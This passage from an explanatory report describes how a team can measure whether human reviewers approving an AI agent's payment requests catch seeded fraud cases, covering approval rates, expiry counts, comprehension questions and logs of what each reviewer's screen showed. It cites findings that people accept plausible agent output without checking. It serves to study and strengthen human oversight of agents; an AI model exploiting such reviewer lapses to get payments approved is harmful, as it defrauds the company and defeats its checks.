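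The team should report the unsafe and legitimate approval rates together, and it has to decide how to count the other answers. A refusal still counts if the reviewer called the supplier first. An edit that sends the money to the right account is a success, even though a payment went out. A request that expires belongs in neither rate, because when nobody opens a planted fraud, the company loses no money but no reviewer has caught the fraud.

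After some decisions, the screen can show one comprehension question, such as "Where did the account number come from?" Showing it before the decision would point the reviewer to the problem. Reviewers' own impressions are a poor substitute for this question. In a preliminary study by Dissanayake and colleagues, 12 people accepted plausible results from an agent without checking them thoroughly, and realized this only in retrospect. Speed is also a poor measure, since the faster checks that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed weren't meaningfully more accurate.

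The share of requests that expire shows whether the deadlines suit the reviewers' workload. The team should count expired requests by time of day, by whether anyone opened them and, for seeded cases, by whether they were safe or unsafe. If unsafe cases expire more often than safe ones, the 5 percent assumed for Halden Parts may be too low for unanswered requests.

Finally, the team needs a log of what the screen showed each reviewer, including the order of the options, any details hidden behind a click, and whether he opened them. A copy of the data sent to his phone isn't enough, because the phone may have cut off the last lines. If he approves a planted fraud, the team can check whether the line about the 22 earlier payments was on his screen. If it was missing, the request needs fixing; otherwise, the team should look at how many requests he had already answered that day.
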